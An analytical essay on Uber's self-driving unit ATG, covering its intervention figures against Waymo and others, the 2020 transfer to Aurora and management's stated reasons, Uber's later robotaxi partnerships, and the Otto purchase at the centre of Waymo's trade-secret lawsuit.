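Waymo reported to California that operators had taken control 124 times in 636,000 miles between December 2015 and November 2016, or about once every 5,100 miles. Writers soon compared this with Uber's 0.8 miles. CleanTechnica's *California Stats Show Uber’s Self-Driving Tech Is ~5,000 Times Worse Than Waymo’s* (2017) made this comparison, although its Uber figures match Recode's leak and not any filing with the state.

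Five thousand times is an overestimate of Waymo's lead. Waymo told California that its cars also left automated mode many thousands of times a year for routine reasons, and it did not report those. Uber's figure of 0.8 miles per takeover includes takeovers for unclear lane markings and bad weather, many of which might not have appeared in a Waymo filing. If Waymo left out 20,000 takeovers, a generous estimate, it would have had about one every 32 miles, which is still 40 times better than Uber.

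If only Uber's critical interventions are counted, it had one every 200 miles against Waymo's one every 5,100, which makes Waymo about 25 times better. This estimate probably favours Uber, because its critical category looks narrower than California's definition. *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019) explains that California counts any takeover that follows a failure of the technology or that safety requires. Even a 25-fold gap is very large for a company that expected to overtake its rival soon.

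In November 2017, five months after Kalanick left, Waymo began running minivans with no test driver behind the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix (Korosec, 2017, *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*). That achievement does not depend on how anyone counts interventions. It came ten months after Levandowski's target date for Uber to do the same.

Kalanick's claim that Uber was "only behind Waymo" is easier to defend if it refers to scale. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, reported about 54 miles per intervention in 2016, far better than Uber. But Cruise drove only 9,776 miles in California that year, and Uber's cars drove twice that distance in one week of March 2017. Uber was plausibly second in miles driven, but not in driving quality.

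### A 13-mile target and a 0.4-mile result

A year later the New York Times obtained 100 pages of Uber documents and published its findings days after the Tempe crash. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that, as of March 2018, ATG was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Some outlets, including Boing Boing, mistook this target for what the cars achieved. Thirteen miles is slightly more than one lap of the Tempe loop. Waymo's cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California in 2017. Uber's cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles such as lorries.

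The target suggests progress. In March 2017 the team's cars managed 0.67 and 1.3 miles on its Arizona routes. It would not have set a target of 13 miles a year later unless the cars were driving much better or it had changed what it counted. If the driving had improved, most of the improvement came after Kalanick left.

Uber's official figure for the same winter was far lower. It told California that its cars had needed 70,165 interventions in 26,899 miles, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, or one about every 0.4 miles. The filing covers the year from December 2017, but Uber took its cars off the road everywhere in March 2018, so the miles date from the first four months. Uber came last of the 28 companies that Crowe listed. These are some of them:

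| Company | Miles per intervention, 2017 | Miles per intervention, 2018 | Miles driven in California, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 5,596 | 11,017 | 1,271,587 |
| Cruise | 1,254 | 5,205 | 447,621 |
| Zoox | 283 | 1,923 | 30,764 |
| Baidu | 41 | 206 | 18,093 |
| Aurora | no figure | 100 | 32,858 |
| Apple | no figure | 1.1 | 79,745 |
| Uber | no figure | 0.4 | 26,899 |

Some outlets, including Axios' *By the numbers* (2019), gave Waymo's 2018 average as 11,154 miles, but Waymo (2019) itself published 11,017.

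ATG's cars recorded 0.4 miles per intervention in California, while the team was aiming for 13 in Arizona. The cars are very unlikely to have performed that much worse in California, so much of the difference must come from what Uber counted as an intervention. The reasons it gave California included precaution and location as well as software faults.

### What the comparisons can still show

Apple is the best example of how much the definition matters. Until June 2018 it reported every takeover, by human or software. In July it began to report only "important" ones, which might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. Its average distance between reported takeovers rose from 1.1 miles to 2,005, as MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) explained. Each company decides what to report, and it is unclear what Uber counted. According to IBTimes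 UK, the figures Recode obtained left out takeovers at the end of a journey, but Uber told Anand that its disengagements could include them.

Companies also test for different purposes. Cruise did most of its driving in San Francisco, and its co-founder Kyle Vogt said a minute there was worth about an hour in the suburbs, where Waymo mainly tested. Waymo said it sent its cars to places that would challenge them. The California DMV (2019), which collects the reports, warned that they were not meant for comparing companies.

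That warning rules out ranking Zoox against Nuro, but not every comparison. In Apple's case, a difference in definitions turned 1 mile into 2,000, so Uber's 0.4 alone does not prove that its cars were the worst in California. The case against ATG is stronger because several kinds of evidence agree. Uber's own count of near-disasters put it well behind Waymo. Its engineers thought the target for driverless operation was too ambitious, its documents described ordinary situations that the cars could not handle, and Waymo removed the driver at a time when Uber could not.

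The California figures also partly support Kalanick, because they show that a company starting behind Waymo can narrow the gap. Between 2017 and 2018 Waymo doubled its average, while Cruise improved about fourfold and Zoox nearly sevenfold. If ATG was 25 times behind in March 2017, the estimate most favourable to it, and then improved every year as quickly as Cruise or Zoox did that year, it would have drawn level with Waymo between late 2019 and the summer of 2021. That is slower than "short order", but it is not absurd, and it is around the date of the sale.

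The calculation assumes that ATG could have sustained for several years a pace that its best rivals reached in a good year, and that the rivals' gains came from better driving rather than changes in counting. ATG also had a crash and a software rewrite, either of which would upset the calculation.

### What the cars could do in 2020

In late September 2020, ten weeks before the sale, Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Uber had spent around $2.5 billion on a car that could not go more than half a mile without a problem. Three weeks before the report, a manager at ATG sent Khosrowshahi a 1,500-word email. The car "doesn't drive well" and "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers", the manager wrote, and the unit had gone so long without meaningful progress that someone had to speak up "before a disaster befalls us". Efrati saw the email, confirmed who had sent it, and found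 that the same view was common across Uber. That makes it less likely that the manager was simply wrong or was fighting a rival inside the unit, which Efrati described as riven by infighting.

According to other parts of the report quoted by Gizmodo Australia, ATG had tried to make a car drive the one-mile stretch between its two Pittsburgh offices, to carry staff back and forth, and had given up. Software leaders said that automating one route would not help them build software for many routes. Other managers thought the failure made it look as if Uber could not do the job.

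In July 2020 ATG's leaders still planned to have a car in Pittsburgh with no human backup by the end of 2021. A prototype would first need to pass 28,778 test cases, each a situation such as letting a pedestrian cross at a four-way stop. According to its own data, ATG was 3.9 per cent of the way towards working out how to test whether the car was ready for these situations.

Bloomberg's account from the same month, in BusinessLIVE, fits this. Uber was running fewer than ten cars a week on public roads, down from 43 in March 2017. In Washington the automated system was switched off, and in Pittsburgh the cars used it only "as needed". This was partly because the pandemic had stopped road tests for a time, and partly because engineers were replacing the software platform that Uber had licensed from Carnegie Mellon since 2015. They had planned to take six months but had taken more than 18. Earlier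 that year, cars on the new platform had sometimes lost computing power and stopped after a few hundred yards.

Meanwhile, Lyft had given more than 100,000 rides in Las Vegas in cars from Motional, another self-driving company. Cruise had made 50,000 automated grocery deliveries during the pandemic, and Zoox had permission to test in California without a safety driver. By 2020, the claim that Uber was behind only Waymo was false on every measure Bloomberg reported.

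### Whether the cars got worse after Kalanick left

Both before and after Kalanick left, ATG recorded a "bad experience" whenever a car braked too hard, jerked or otherwise alarmed its passengers. These occurred every 4.5 miles on average in mid-January 2017 and every two miles a month later. In 2019 they occurred every third of a mile, according to the passages that Gizmodo Australia quoted, though ATG's leaders had hoped to reach ten miles between them by that autumn.

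On those figures, the ride was at least six times worse two years after Kalanick left. But ATG may have counted more strictly after the crash, and may have been driving on harder streets. One person who worked on the cars told The Information that they were better than the data indicated. The research was also slow to reach the cars. Schwartz found that much of Urtasun's work was still in academic prototypes in early 2019. One of her papers from October 2018 described large vehicles blocking the sensors' view of the lane, and ATG's cars had been struggling next to large vehicles in March that year.

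If the decline was real, Kalanick is partly right, because the programme went badly under his successors. They continued to fund it. Based on Uber's share filing and the reported spending of about $500 million a year, they spent roughly $1.5 billion of the $2.5 billion after June 2017. But the same evidence contradicts the rest of his claim, because the project Uber gave up in 2020 was not about to overtake Waymo or any other competitor.

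The remaining claim is that Uber had a real chance in 2017 and the people who took over wasted it. Bloomberg's reporters gave this some support when they wrote that the self-driving group "went on the back burner" while Khosrowshahi repaired Uber's reputation and dropped its losing businesses abroad. Kalanick would have given ATG more attention, but it is less clear whether attention was what it lacked, since it had plenty in 2016 and still missed its dates. Kalanick doesn't seem to remember the early cars very fondly. According to an automatic podcast summary on the site TubeGraph, he compared his first ride in one, in Pittsburgh, to getting off a roller coaster.

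### Atoms and Uber's investment in it

Kalanick's new company, Atoms, is a robotics business for the food, mining and transport industries. He unveiled it in March 2026, after it had grown without publicity for eight years inside his property business, City Storage Systems, which also owns CloudKitchens, an operator of kitchens for delivery-only restaurants. Ma (2026), in *Travis Kalanick sees benefits of being in stealth mode for 8 years*, reported him as saying that secrecy had attracted people who "want to build and do not need to be famous", a quieter ideal than the one employees had worked under at his Uber.

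Atoms then bought Pronto, which makes self-driving systems for mines and other industrial sites. Pronto's head was Levandowski, who had been convicted of stealing a trade secret from Google and pardoned by President Trump. By March, Uber was reportedly considering an investment in Kalanick's venture, according to Asianet Newsable. Dina (2026) reported in *Kalanick raises $1.7B for Atoms, and Uber invests too* that Uber joined the funding round that Andreessen Horowitz led in July.

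When the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Atoms was working on robotaxis, the company replied that it was "an industrial software company" with "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market". It added that Uber was a partner and might use Atoms' technology in its ride business if helpful. The Next Web's *Uber put $100m into the company that hired Anthony Levandowski* noted that these two statements seemed at odds and that nothing published had settled the matter. Both could be true if Atoms plans to supply driving software while Uber runs the service, which would be the opposite of the rivalry Kalanick feared in 2016.

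Uber's $100 million is about what ATG used to spend in ten weeks, and it buys a share in someone else's development work without the cost of running it. The investment is therefore not an admission that Kalanick was right about ATG. A successful Atoms robotaxi would not prove that ATG would have succeeded either, because Kalanick would be building it with the AI of 2026, years after Waymo had shown that robotaxis could work.

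## Why Uber's management says it sold the unit

Khosrowshahi gave his fullest explanation of the sale in February 2025, more than four years after he signed it, in the business newsletter Stratechery's *An Interview with Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi About Aggregation and Autonomy*. The interviewer asked whether the death in Arizona had changed his mind about self-driving cars or only settled a decision he was already close to making. "I think we were leaning that way," he answered. He said the crash was a very important factor, but "a couple of issues were more paramount."

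He gave four reasons, one of which was the crash. He also cited money, because the pandemic had made capital scarce and Uber's losses had risen from $2 billion to $4 billion a year. ATG accounted for a significant share of them. Third, he said ATG had kept partners away. Uber ran ATG separately from the ride business, but companies such as Waymo did not believe in the separation and would not put their cars on a platform that competed with them. Uber had to choose between building its own cars and carrying other companies' cars. Finally, he said Uber was good at algorithms and operations, but "hardware was not our superpower." He thought very few companies, such as Tesla and Apple, were great at both hardware and software.

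This is the seller's own account, given after partnerships had become Uber's strategy, when he had good reason to present the sale as the start of that strategy. The interviewer told him he agreed with his theory of the market, so he did not press him hard.

The list also omits two things that were clear in 2020. The cars drove badly, as one of ATG's managers had told Khosrowshahi by email that September. Investors including SoftBank and Benchmark had also spent months privately urging him to rethink the self-driving strategy because of its cost and long time frame, Fortune reported on the day of the sale.

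Still, Khosrowshahi's account explains the date of the sale better than the popular one does. Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, wrote that Uber abandoned its programme "nearly 10 years ago" after a fatal crash and a trade-secrets lawsuit. Uber gave it up in 2020, nearly three years after both events. If Khosrowshahi was already leaning towards an exit in 2018, Uber did not say so publicly. Thirteen months after the crash, the company told prospective shareholders that it expected to spend more on self-driving technologies in the near term, according to Axios. He may have meant that he was leaning that way by 2020, which fits the record much better.

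### Whether Uber was short of money

The pandemic sharply reduced revenue from rides, Uber's main business. In the second quarter of 2020 it was $790 million, down 67 per cent from $2.4 billion a year earlier. Rides were the profitable part of the company and helped to pay for the rest.

But annual losses did not go from $2 billion to $4 billion. Uber's results for 2020 allow several ways of measuring the loss, and none of them doubled:

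| Measure | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA loss | $2.7 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Operating loss without stock-based pay | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Cash used in operations | $4.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Net loss | $8.5 billion | $6.8 billion |

Adjusted EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and Uber also leaves out stock-based pay and a number of unusual costs. Its managers had promised investors a profit on this measure in 2021. The $4 billion can be found in the table, but the $2 billion cannot. Even in the first half of 2020, the adjusted loss ran at a yearly rate of only about $2.9 billion, partly because Uber cut its workforce and other costs that spring, aiming to save at least $1 billion a year. Khosrowshahi may have been remembering what he feared in April 2020 rather than what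 happened.

The company was not about to run out of cash either. Its unrestricted cash and short-term investments fell from $11.3 billion to $6.8 billion over the year, but $1.5 billion of the drop came from buying other businesses. Within weeks of completing the ATG sale, Uber agreed to buy Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company, for about $1.1 billion in stock and cash.

Khosrowshahi's explanation to analysts at the time was less dramatic than his later version. In Uber's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021), he described a year of 17 transactions meant to focus the company on rides and delivery. He said that selling "non-core operations", together with other savings, had cut annualised losses by over $1 billion. Delivery bookings had more than doubled in a year, and he planned to put another $200 million to $250 million into groceries and similar lines. So Uber was choosing where to spend, and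 it favoured delivery over ATG's self-driving technology, which Kalanick had called existential in 2016.

Estimates of ATG's cost differ. Uber reported ATG in a segment with Elevate, its flying-taxi project, which lost $130 million in the last quarter of 2019 and $72 million in the last quarter of 2020, or about $290 million a year at the later rate. Fortune put ATG's spending at roughly $500 million a year. Some of the gap arises because the segment figure leaves out stock-based pay and counts $25 million a quarter from Toyota as revenue. ATG was also doing very little road testing by late 2020.

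Much of that money came from outside Uber. In 2019 three outside investors had put $1 billion into the subsidiary that held ATG, and Toyota had agreed to pay up to $300 million more over three years for joint development. At $500 million a year, $1.3 billion would last about two and a half years from July 2019, to roughly the end of 2021. People familiar with ATG also told Bloomberg that its funds would run out then. Uber therefore did not have to find money for ATG in 2020 because of the pandemic, but the pandemic made it much less attractive to start paying again in 2022.

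ATG's losses counted in Uber's published results, whoever supplied the cash, which mattered because Uber had promised a profit. Uber made its first quarterly profit on the adjusted measure, $8 million, in the third quarter of 2021. A unit losing $72 million a quarter would have turned that into a loss.

Continuing to compete would probably also have cost more than ATG was spending. According to Carrier Management (2019), Cruise spent $728 million in 2018 and expected to spend more than $1 billion in 2019, while Uber spent $457 million in 2018 on self-driving and other projects. Waymo raised $2.25 billion in 2020. The financial explanation is sound if it means that Uber was unwilling to spend as much as its rivals. Khosrowshahi's talk of survival makes the financial pressure sound more urgent than it appears in Uber's accounts.

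### What the 2019 investors bought

Investors had valued ATG at $7.25 billion the year before the sale, and people who think Uber sold too cheaply cite that figure. The terms of that investment, which appear in Uber's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2021, make the valuation less impressive.

Toyota paid $400 million, SoftBank $333 million and Denso, a Japanese maker of car parts, $267 million. Together they received 14.2 per cent of ATG, Uber's self-driving subsidiary, as preferred units with a 4.5 per cent yearly dividend. If Uber sold ATG, the investors could claim their original money plus any unpaid dividends, or their share of the price, whichever was greater. From July 2026 SoftBank could also make Uber buy back its units for at least what SoftBank had paid.

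An investor with this protection loses money only if the whole company turns out to be worth less than the investment, so it can accept a higher price per unit. The $7.25 billion valuation was therefore based on the price of protected units, and Uber's unprotected 85.8 per cent was worth less per unit than that price.

The protection also shifted the risk of a fall in ATG's value from the outside investors to Uber. When Uber sold ATG, it valued their interest on its books at about $1.1 billion, more than they had invested. Without the protection, a 14.2 per cent share of what Aurora paid would have been worth roughly half that.

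### The terms of the sale

Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), a securities filing that Khosrowshahi signed on 7 December 2020, outlines the deal. Aurora would take over ATG through a series of mergers, and Uber would invest $400 million in cash in Aurora. Uber would then hold about 26 per cent of Aurora, or about 40 per cent together with ATG's outside investors and the employees who moved across. The two companies also agreed to work together to put self-driving vehicles on Uber's network.

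Uber received no cash for the unit and handed over money along with it, which is why Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) put "sell" and "sale" in quotation marks. In the same week, Uber transferred its flying taxi unit, Elevate, to Joby Aviation, a start-up building electric aircraft, and invested $75 million in Joby.

Aurora needed the money. It had about 600 employees and had raised $765 million in total, and it was taking on about 1,200 people whose work cost around $500 million a year. Uber's investment covered less than ten months of that cost. In one sense Uber did pay to be rid of ATG, because few buyers could have afforded to run the unit even if they got it for free. But Uber also got Aurora shares for its money, so its net payment depends on the value of those shares.

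Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. Forty per cent of that is $4 billion, the figure usually given for ATG. Tech Brew called it a 45 per cent cut from 2019. But the $4 billion includes Uber's own cash. Without it, ATG sold for $3.6 billion, about half the 2019 price.

Even that depends on the $10 billion figure being right. Aurora's last known valuation, in 2019, was a little over $3 billion. If its original business was still worth $3 billion, and its existing owners kept 60 per cent of the combined company, the combined company was worth $5 billion and ATG about $1.6 billion. Nobody tested either number at the time by paying cash for the shares.

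Uber booked a $1.6 billion profit on the sale when it closed on 19 January 2021, even though it had seemed to be giving the unit away. Companies generally deduct research spending from their profits as they spend the money, so very little of it remains on the books as an asset. ATG's assets stood at about $500 million, and Uber calculated its profit by comparing the value of the Aurora shares with that figure, not with the roughly $2.5 billion it had spent.

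### What became of ATG

The move reunited some of the staff with former colleagues. Drew Bagnell, Aurora's chief technology officer, had left Carnegie Mellon in 2015 to help form ATG, then left ATG to help found Aurora. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, had led Google's self-driving team before it became Waymo. Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had backed Aurora, was a friendly go-between in the deal. He said in Greylock's *Go Anywhere, Get Anything* that he and Khosrowshahi had worked on it "somewhat together".

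In 2021 Raquel Urtasun, ATG's chief scientist, founded Waabi, a Toronto company that develops self-driving trucks. Uber later invested in it.

Uber did not get its robotaxis from Aurora. The agreement guaranteed that Aurora's self-driving vehicles would launch on Uber's network, but the companies announced at the same time that Aurora would put trucks into service before passenger cars. Aurora began commercial driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025. This was an odd result for Uber, which had closed its own truck project in 2018 to concentrate on cars.

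Uber recorded a paper gain of $1.6 billion on its Aurora shares in 2021, including $471 million in the second quarter. Aurora listed on the stock market that November, and its shares lost most of their value in 2022.

### Whether ATG had kept partners and good hardware away

The partnership explanation holds only if other developers refused to work with Uber because of ATG and became willing once Uber sold the unit.

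The evidence for the refusal is mostly Khosrowshahi's word. His account is plausible, because a developer that put its cars on Uber's app would have shown a direct rival where its cars went and how often people wanted them. But Waymo had also sued Uber in 2017, accusing it of stealing technology, and settled only in February 2018. It might well have stayed away even if Uber had closed ATG the week they settled.

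Waymo did eventually agree to work with Uber. In the Stratechery interview, Khosrowshahi looked forward to offering Waymo cars on Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo would supply the cars and the driving software, Uber would supply the passengers, and a fleet company called Moove would clean, charge and repair the cars. By December 2025 Uber had more than 20 partners in autonomous vehicles, according to On with Kara Swisher's *The End of Human Driving?* (2025). So many companies would probably not have signed up with Uber if it had also been building its own system.

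However, the services in Austin and Atlanta opened more than four years after the sale, which is a problem for a simple version of this argument. Selling ATG may have been necessary for the partnerships, but they did not follow quickly because hardly any developer had a driverless car to offer in 2020. Uber could have kept developing its own cars for a while without losing much business from partners.

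Uber's disposals in 2020 fit his explanation about hardware. In the spring it got rid of JUMP, its electric bicycle and scooter business, at a loss of $27 million, followed by ATG and Elevate in the same week of December. All three made Uber responsible for physical machines. It kept the businesses in which other people own the cars, bikes and kitchens.

Hardware is a poor explanation of ATG's own troubles, however. ATG bought its cars from Volvo, and its worst reported problems in 2020 were in the software, which is supposed to be Uber's strength. Hardware is a reason not to own a fleet, but it does not explain why a software company spent five years on driving software and got so little for it.

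### Whether the bet on partnerships has paid

Khosrowshahi expects the robotaxi business to resemble the hotel business, where one company owns the building, another manages it, a third lends its brand, and a site such as Expedia, which he used to run, brings in guests. Investors would own the robotaxis, fleet companies would maintain them, and Waymo or another developer would supply the self-driving system. Uber would bring in passengers and sometimes manage the fleet.

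He argues that an expensive car must be busy to pay for itself, and that Uber can keep it busier than anyone else can. In May 2025 he told investors that the average Waymo on Uber in Austin was completing more trips a day than 99 per cent of Uber's drivers there. This early result shows there was plenty of demand. But a robotaxi can work nearly all day and many Uber drivers work only a few hours, so the comparison is little help in judging whether Waymo would have done worse with its own app.

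Uber has since done much more than find passengers. In July 2025 it agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid, an American maker of luxury electric cars, and a further sum in Nuro, a start-up that develops driving software. Under the plan, Uber or its fleet partners would buy at least 20,000 Lucid cars fitted with Nuro's system over six years, for use only on Uber's app. Uber has also invested in Rivian, another electric carmaker, and the interviewer in *Dara Khosrowshahi on replacing Uber drivers — and himself — with AI* singled out that investment as especially big. These investments are in addition to the $100 million for Kalanick's Atoms.

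On 24 November 2026 Uber, Lucid and Nuro announced that they had begun tests on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody behind the wheel. Moon (2026), in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, judged the service almost ready for the public. Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, gives the details:

- **Where:** four neighbouring cities in Silicon Valley, including Palo Alto and Sunnyvale. The companies plan to add others in the Bay Area in 2027.
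- **Preparation:** Nuro had tested the cars day and night in the Bay Area and Houston since December 2025 with a person in the driver's seat. It had also run them empty on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and with drivers who ignored right of way.
- **Permission:** California gave Nuro a driverless testing permit for the Lucid car in May 2026, and only six companies hold one.
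- **Next steps:** Uber's employees will ride first. The public launch, which has slipped, is now due in the first quarter of 2027.

ATG had planned to put a car on the road in Pittsburgh with no human backup by the end of 2021. Uber has reached that stage five years later, using another company's software. ATG's date was never realistic, so Uber has not necessarily lost five years. But Waymo ran cars without human backup in Arizona in November 2017, nine years before the Lucid and Nuro cars that Uber is backing.

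### The case that Uber is paying for the sale

Critics of the sale can argue that Uber is now buying back piece by piece what it gave away. In 2020 it owned about 86 per cent of a self-driving developer and paid $400 million to give it up. It has since committed at least that much to Lucid and Atoms, not counting Nuro, Rivian and Waabi, and it controls none of the five companies.

Uber is also losing the advantage that Khosrowshahi said it had over hardware companies. Its drivers have always bought, cleaned and insured their own cars. If a Lucid robotaxi cost $80,000, a fleet of 20,000 would cost $1.6 billion, more than three years of ATG's budget.

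The more serious worry is bargaining power. Uber can take about a fifth of each fare because millions of separate drivers supply the rides and none of them can negotiate. The Stratechery interviewer pointed out that robotaxis might come from a few large companies, as airline seats do. Khosrowshahi knows this problem from Expedia. He had explained earlier in the interview that flights attracted customers to the site but were "not great in terms of transactional economics", and that the real money came from thousands of small hotels. If Waymo and Tesla end up supplying most robotaxis, Uber will be in the position Expedia was in with airlines, dealing with suppliers large enough to negotiate its share of each fare.

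Waymo can also operate without Uber. When the two men spoke, it was running its own service in San Francisco and had a solid share of the market. Khosrowshahi agreed that riding in a Waymo was delightful, and acknowledged that it "remains to be seen" whether passengers would open Waymo's app first and use Uber's only as a fallback.

### Uber's answer

Khosrowshahi replied that robotaxi owners can earn more through Uber, even though it keeps about 20 per cent of each fare, because their cars complete more trips. A robotaxi that makes 100 trips a week through its owner's app would need to make 125 through Uber for the owner to earn the same. The owner earns more if trips rise by more than 25 per cent, and he said the early gains were much higher. He gave the example of a car that waits two minutes for its next passenger instead of ten. If each trip takes 15 minutes, that car would complete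 about 47 per cent more trips.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the extra trips. If charging, cleaning and wear cost 30 per cent of each fare, an owner working alone keeps 70 per cent and one working through Uber keeps 50, so Uber has to bring 40 per cent more trips for the owner to earn as much. His illustrative car would still earn more through Uber, but only slightly. However, an owner with their own app would also have to pay for advertising and customer service, which Uber already has.

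He also argued that demand for rides varies too much for robotaxis alone. In some seasons, he said, it falls to 35 per cent of its peak. A company that owned enough cars for the busiest week would have most of them parked for much of the year, while Uber can add human drivers at busy times and pay them only when they work. He expects robotaxis to meet the steady part of demand and human drivers to cover the rest, and thinks even Tesla will find this cheaper than running a ride service on its own. He noted that McDonald's still sells through Uber Eats, although it has a famous brand and its own app.

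Since no one can be sure who will own the robotaxis, Uber wants to be paid for looking after them. Semafor's *Uber’s $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world* (2026) described Uber's plan to service, charge, insure, finance and wash them for large outside owners. That would give Uber some income even from fleets that did not need its passengers, though many other companies can wash and charge cars.

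This reasoning depends on there being many suppliers of self-driving software. Khosrowshahi said that five years earlier he would have called software the hardest part of the business, but that many companies now looked likely to finish it, and that the shortage would be in cars suitable for mass production. If he is right, the software will become cheap, and ATG would have been an expensive way to make something Uber could buy. If only Waymo and one or two others reach a high standard, Uber sold its only chance of controlling a supplier, though ATG's record in 2020 suggests that chance was poor.

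Uber can help an owner who has more cars than passengers, but a company with a popular app and too few cars to meet demand, as Waymo may have in its best cities, gains very little from giving Uber a fifth of the fare.

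## The Otto purchase and the Waymo lawsuit

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, accusing it of using its purchase of Otto, a self-driving truck start-up, to get hold of Waymo's technology. Khosrowshahi did not list the lawsuit among his reasons for selling ATG, but it is one of the best tests of the culture explanation because Kalanick made the main decisions himself and had to explain them under oath.

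### How the deal began

Anthony Levandowski had helped to start Google's self-driving project in 2009. In the summer of 2015, while he still worked there, he told a colleague that he would like to found a start-up and that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Google's lidar. He had already talked to Brian McClendon, an Uber executive, according to Alsup (2017), in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*. William Alsup, the federal judge in the case, pieced together what Levandowski did next from computer records, company papers and the colleague's statement:

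- **11 December 2015:** Levandowski downloads more than 14,000 confidential files to his work laptop, about a fifth of them by size from the lidar folders.
- **14 December:** He connects a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours.
- **18 December:** He wipes the laptop by installing a new operating system.
- **5 January 2016:** He tells the colleague that he plans to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at his new company.
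- **15 January:** He forms Ottomotto, usually called Otto.
- **27 January:** He resigns from Google without notice.

Kalanick was talking to Levandowski throughout this period. He testified that he had become unhappy with the pace of Uber's own unit, BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported. He also admitted, in testimony covered by BuzzFeed News' *Former Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Grilled In Self-Driving Car Suit*, that at a meeting in late 2015 the two men discussed Uber's purchase of a company that did not yet exist. He explained that Levandowski insisted on founding a company and Uber insisted on hiring him. Kalanick's handwritten notes from a meeting on 3 January 2016 include the phrase "laser is the sauce". An Uber employee's notes listed "Lasers, Data, Advice" as what the company wanted from the deal.

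Uber also had an ordinary business reason to buy Otto. ATG was spending about $20 million a month, and John Bares, who ran it before Levandowski, thought a ready-made team would save money. He said such a team was worth more than "25 disparate engineers" hired one at a time.

### The Stroz report and the indemnity

Uber had foreseen Waymo's lawsuit, as Alsup found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018). In January 2016, Uber hired the law firm Morrison & Foerster to advise on claims that Waymo might bring. The outline agreement that Uber and Otto signed that February contained terms for "super duper litigation" by Waymo.

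Under the same agreement, the two companies hired Stroz Friedberg, a firm that examines computers for evidence, to find out whether Levandowski, his co-founder Lior Ron and three other former Google engineers had kept confidential material, according to the firm's *Stroz Report*. Uber also agreed to cover the engineers' costs if Waymo sued them for a "Bad Act", which included stealing trade secrets. This indemnity covered acts before the purchase agreement only if the engineers had told the investigators about them truthfully. Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Corley described these terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re* (2017), in which she told Uber to give Waymo the report.

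Levandowski therefore had a good reason to confess, because Uber would pay for a theft he admitted but not for one he hid. In BuzzFeed News' *Uber's Internal Investigation Into Allegedly Stolen Trade Secrets Was Just Made Public*, an Uber spokesperson defended this arrangement by arguing that the company needed the truth to keep Google's property out, and said that 60 hours of inspections at Uber had turned up no Google material.

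The timing weakens that defence. In early April 2016, Stroz gave Uber's outside lawyers its interview notes, from which lawyers for Otto and Levandowski had removed some passages. On 11 April Uber signed an agreement that required it to complete the purchase even if the engineers had stolen trade secrets. The full report came in August, too late for Uber to withdraw on those grounds. A buyer mainly worried about stolen material would have waited for the full report before committing.

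In the report, Levandowski admitted that he had kept Google information on discs and in his closet. When the report became public in October 2017, The Wall Street Journal's *Key Filing Made in Fight Between Alphabet, Uber* (2017) concluded that Uber had known about the files before it bought Otto. But the report did not establish that Uber had obtained or used them.

### What Uber paid for Otto

The price usually given for Otto is $680 million. That figure comes from Ron, who said the deal was entirely in stock and worth 1 per cent of Uber's latest valuation, according to Fortune's *Uber's $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google* (2016). It included payments that depended on later results. The deal papers Kalanick signed put the price at $592 million.

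Uber paid much less. Cameron Poetzscher, its head of corporate development, testified that the company had paid $100,000 in cash, apparently to each employee, and promised about 12 million shares if the team met its milestones. Levandowski's share of these was 5.31 million, but he had earned none of them when Uber fired him. IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* valued the other 6.69 million at about $221 million, using the $33 a share that SoftBank was offering in late 2017. The Next Web later called $220 million the confirmed price, but it is an estimate, because the true figure depended on Uber's share price and on how many of Otto's staff stayed long enough to collect their shares.

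Waymo argued in court that nobody would pay $680 million for a company with few assets and no product to sell unless they were buying stolen secrets. Uber replied that it had bought "talent, not technology". The milestones fit Uber's account, because the team had to deliver before Uber paid, but they do not rule out Waymo's, since stolen designs would have helped the team to deliver.

### What Waymo could show

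A misdirected email led to the lawsuit. Google's security staff had discovered the downloads in about October 2016, but Waymo had no evidence that anyone was using them. On 13 December one of its lidar suppliers mistakenly emailed a Waymo engineer drawings of a circuit board for Otto and Uber that looked like Waymo's own. Waymo then found a document in which Otto had told Nevada's regulators that it had built a lidar with 64 lasers. On 23 February 2017 Waymo sued, claiming that Otto and Uber were using key parts of its lidar technology, as Fortune (2017) reported.

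A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. A company breaks the law if it acquires or uses a secret that it knows, or should know, was obtained improperly. So Waymo did not strictly need to prove that its designs had gone into Uber's cars, but it did need to connect an actual trade secret to Uber, not just to Levandowski.

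In May 2017 Alsup ruled on Waymo's request for emergency protection. He found the first half of its case strong, namely that Levandowski had taken the files and that Uber knew or should have known this when it hired him. Uber did not deny that he had taken them. A manager who left Waymo for Otto had signed a promise not to bring confidential material, but Uber offered no evidence that Levandowski had done the same, and it could find no document limiting his role in its lidar work.

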